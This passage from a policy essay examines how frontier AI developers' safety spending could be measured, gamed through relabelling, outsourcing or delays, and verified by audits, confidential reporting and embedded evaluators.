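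A developer can also raise its measured safety share by moving capabilities research to an outside partner. Suppose its research uses 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety. If a partner takes over 40 units of capabilities research, safety's share of the remaining 60 units rises to 10%. Dean and Larsen count external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company could use it without explicit deception. They recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they are not doing this. A false statement would be easier to punish than an omission.

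### The cost of waiting

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted to better protect its weights and improve the alignment of its models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

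The income and market position a developer may lose by waiting do not count as spending. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that every week of waiting also gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

An older case suggests how large the loss can be. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and chose to keep testing it rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic had about 50 employees at the time, so the lost income may have been many times its budget. But the estimate assumes that Claude would have had much of ChatGPT's success, which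 nobody can know.

The loss from a six-week delay depends on what competitors do. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week in profit. If a rival's next model would end those sales on the same date either way, the developer loses six weeks of profit, or $300 million. If the whole sales period instead moves back six weeks, the developer loses little more than the interest on the delayed profit.

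A delay can also change the safety share by accident. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a quarter on R&D, of which $300 million is for safety and $500 million is for the first weeks of a large training run. Its safety share is 6%. If it postpones the run to the next quarter and stops renting the chips, the share rises to 6.7%, then falls to 5.5% when the run begins and R&D spending reaches $5.5 billion. A developer that has already committed to pay for the chips would see no change in its total, because it would pay the same amount and use the chips for other work.

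Outsiders also have difficulty confirming a delay. Tech Trenches' sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It reports that the prospectus had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the company's risk factors in October, before the essay presented it as a safety measure. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure makes the delay more credible, but it does not confirm how long the delay was or the reason for it.

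Anthropic's share price does not help estimate the cost. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news appeared, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

Developers should report delays in days, separately from spending, and say what work continued during them. To make these reports credible, a developer could give its training schedule to an outside evaluator in advance. The evaluator could later confirm, without publishing the schedule, that a date had moved.

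### When AI agents do the safety work

Developers are handing more of their research to AI agents, which moves part of its cost from wages to compute. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today. Anthropic says an AI "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

One safety experiment shows how much the cost can change. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed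 23% of it in a week.

The two researchers would have cost about $38,000 for the week at the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a safety employee. The agents achieved more for less than half the money, and a company that replaced researchers with agents would report lower safety spending and fewer safety staff. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the agents' $18,000 excludes the cost of the people who chose the problem and prepared the experiment. Agents may also do much worse on problems without a clear score.

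Suppose a safety team costs $40 million in wages and $20 million in compute. The developer moves half of the staff to other work and spends $10 million more on compute for agents that do the same research. Headcount falls by half, spending on safety compute rises by half, and total spending falls from $60 million to $50 million. A critic could cite the drop in headcount and the company could cite the rise in compute, though the amount of research is unchanged.

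Adding wages and compute solves only part of the problem, because the price of research is also changing. Economists normally adjust spending for price changes with an index, but Jensen and Webster warn that fixed-weight indexes work badly for products such as computers, whose quality changes quickly. Such an index would work badly for agents' time too, because next year's agent may do in an hour what this year's cannot do at all.

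No single figure can correct for this. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. For safety, a developer could publish its wages, compute, number of completed projects, and how much of each project AI agents did. The number of projects is a crude measure, but it would show whether a smaller budget had meant less work.

### Relabelling

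A developer can meet a target for safety's share of spending by relabeling existing work. For example, a developer with an R&D budget of $1 billion might spend $60 million of it on safety. To reach a target of one third, it would need to count another $273 million. It could reclassify $150 million spent on training models to follow instructions, $80 million on reliability tests and $43 million on computer security, all of which have some connection with safety. The published share would rise from 6% to 33% with no change in the work.

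This could happen without a conspiracy, because managers who know that safety projects get approval more easily will describe their work accordingly, and each description may be defensible. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities compute as another loophole that needs no explicit deception. Westover and Sheffield therefore require that a definition still slow AI progress when companies reframe their activities to avoid it, and that reasonable experts largely agree on how to apply it. Few definitions of safety would pass a similar test, because much of what counts as safety work is also work that customers want.

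One of Anthropic's own rules already depends on such a label. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research intended to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt, and that Amodei's essay mentions no one who would check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs. There is no evidence that Anthropic has abused the exemption, but a researcher who wants to use the new model immediately has a reason to describe her project as safety work.

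A legal minimum would also favour companies that define safety spending loosely. Suppose the law requires developers to spend 20% of their R&D budget on safety, and two developers each have a budget of $1 billion, with $100 million of work that is clearly for safety and $150 million of joint work. The developer that counts all the joint work reports 25% and already complies, while the one that counts none reports 10% and must put another $100 million into safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. A minimum share would not meet that condition without a strict common definition of safety spending.

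These problems are a reason not to enforce a target yet, but only a weak reason not to publish measurements. According to Business Today, Anthropic argues that other developers could regularly publish comparable measurements so that outsiders could track changes, though it acknowledges that no standard method exists. Even biased measurements can show a trend. If a developer always overstates its safety share by half, and the true share rises from 4% to 6%, it will report a rise from 6% to 9%, which is also a 50% increase. The trend becomes misleading only if the developer applies the safety label more loosely over time, which is more likely once money or a legal duty depends on it.

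Publication may also improve the records behind the figures. Dean and Larsen expect a disclosure requirement to prompt many internal checks, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not lying. Without official figures, the public has only estimates such as Glass.ai's. Three of the four companies called those estimates too low, but none corrected them. Developers should therefore publish imperfect figures now, and governments should wait to impose a minimum share until auditors have tested how reliable the labels are.

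### What each remedy could verify

Several remedies could make published figures more trustworthy, but they check different things.

| Remedy | What it could verify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published definitions | Whether two figures are meant to cover the same work | Whether the company followed its definition |
| Ranges | How far the total depends on joint costs | Work left out of both ends of the range |
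| Sampled project audits | Roughly how much work has the wrong label | Work done outside the company |
| Confidential reports to governments | Whether a company's figures agree with those of its suppliers | What each job was for, unless officials can inspect it |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Whether labels, dates and staff moves match the work inside | Anything the company keeps from them |
| The EU code's rule on resources | Whether risk management has staff and a budget | Whether the amount is enough, without a standard to judge it by |

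Definitions and ranges are the easiest remedies because a developer could publish both without letting outsiders into its offices. They make honestly reported figures easier to compare but do little to expose misreporting.

Audits of sampled projects go further, but Dean and Larsen would draw the projects for public description only from those that the company labels as non-capabilities work. That sample could reveal capabilities research mislabelled as safety, but not safety research mislabelled as capabilities. An auditor would need samples from both categories to get an accurate total. For a spending figure, the auditor should also select projects in proportion to their dollar cost, because a sample weighted by compute would rarely include work done mainly by people.

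A company's liability for a false figure depends partly on where it publishes the figure. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that developers release under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, then moving them as soon as possible into financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They also want the company to publish its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. They accept that executives could still lie and that staff could mislead the leadership.

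The choice of document matters because a company may treat a legal filing as a formality. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A spending figure is somewhat harder to game because it has to be consistent with audited accounts, but the accounts constrain only the total, not how much of it the company labels as safety.

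Confidential reporting suits figures that would help competitors, and Chan and colleagues recommend it for the distribution of compute and the capital share. A government could give every developer the same form and compare the answers with cloud providers' records of how much compute each had bought. But those records show little about what the compute was used for, so officials would still need to inspect some of the work. If the government then published only industry totals, readers couldn't see the differences between companies, which most people who ask about safety spending want to know.

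Embedded evaluators could check the most. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving outside teams desks, badges and computers at frontier developers, with permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. These evaluators could speak directly to employees and publish without the company's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work beside a bank's staff.

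He said such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To check safety spending, they could inspect a sample of jobs labelled as alignment research, ask reassigned engineers what they now do, and compare a training schedule with the one from three months earlier. They could also verify the 6% share of compute that Anthropic published for July.

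This access has been limited so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. His commentary on Amodei's second essay also argues that developers have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

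Redaction should be a smaller problem for a spending figure than for a study of research methods, because an evaluator could report, without naming any project, that safety's true share of compute was within one percentage point of the published share. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement about joint work, so the evaluator should also publish the rule it applied to that work.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to allocate adequate resources to risk management. This is the remedy closest to a rule on safety spending, but it sets no amount and leaves what counts as "adequate" to judgement. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer how much money, staff and compute it allocates to risk management, and whether it has refused any team's request for more. Refused requests would be especially useful evidence, because a regulator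 who asked about them would have learned of the dispute over compute at OpenAI long before journalists reported it.
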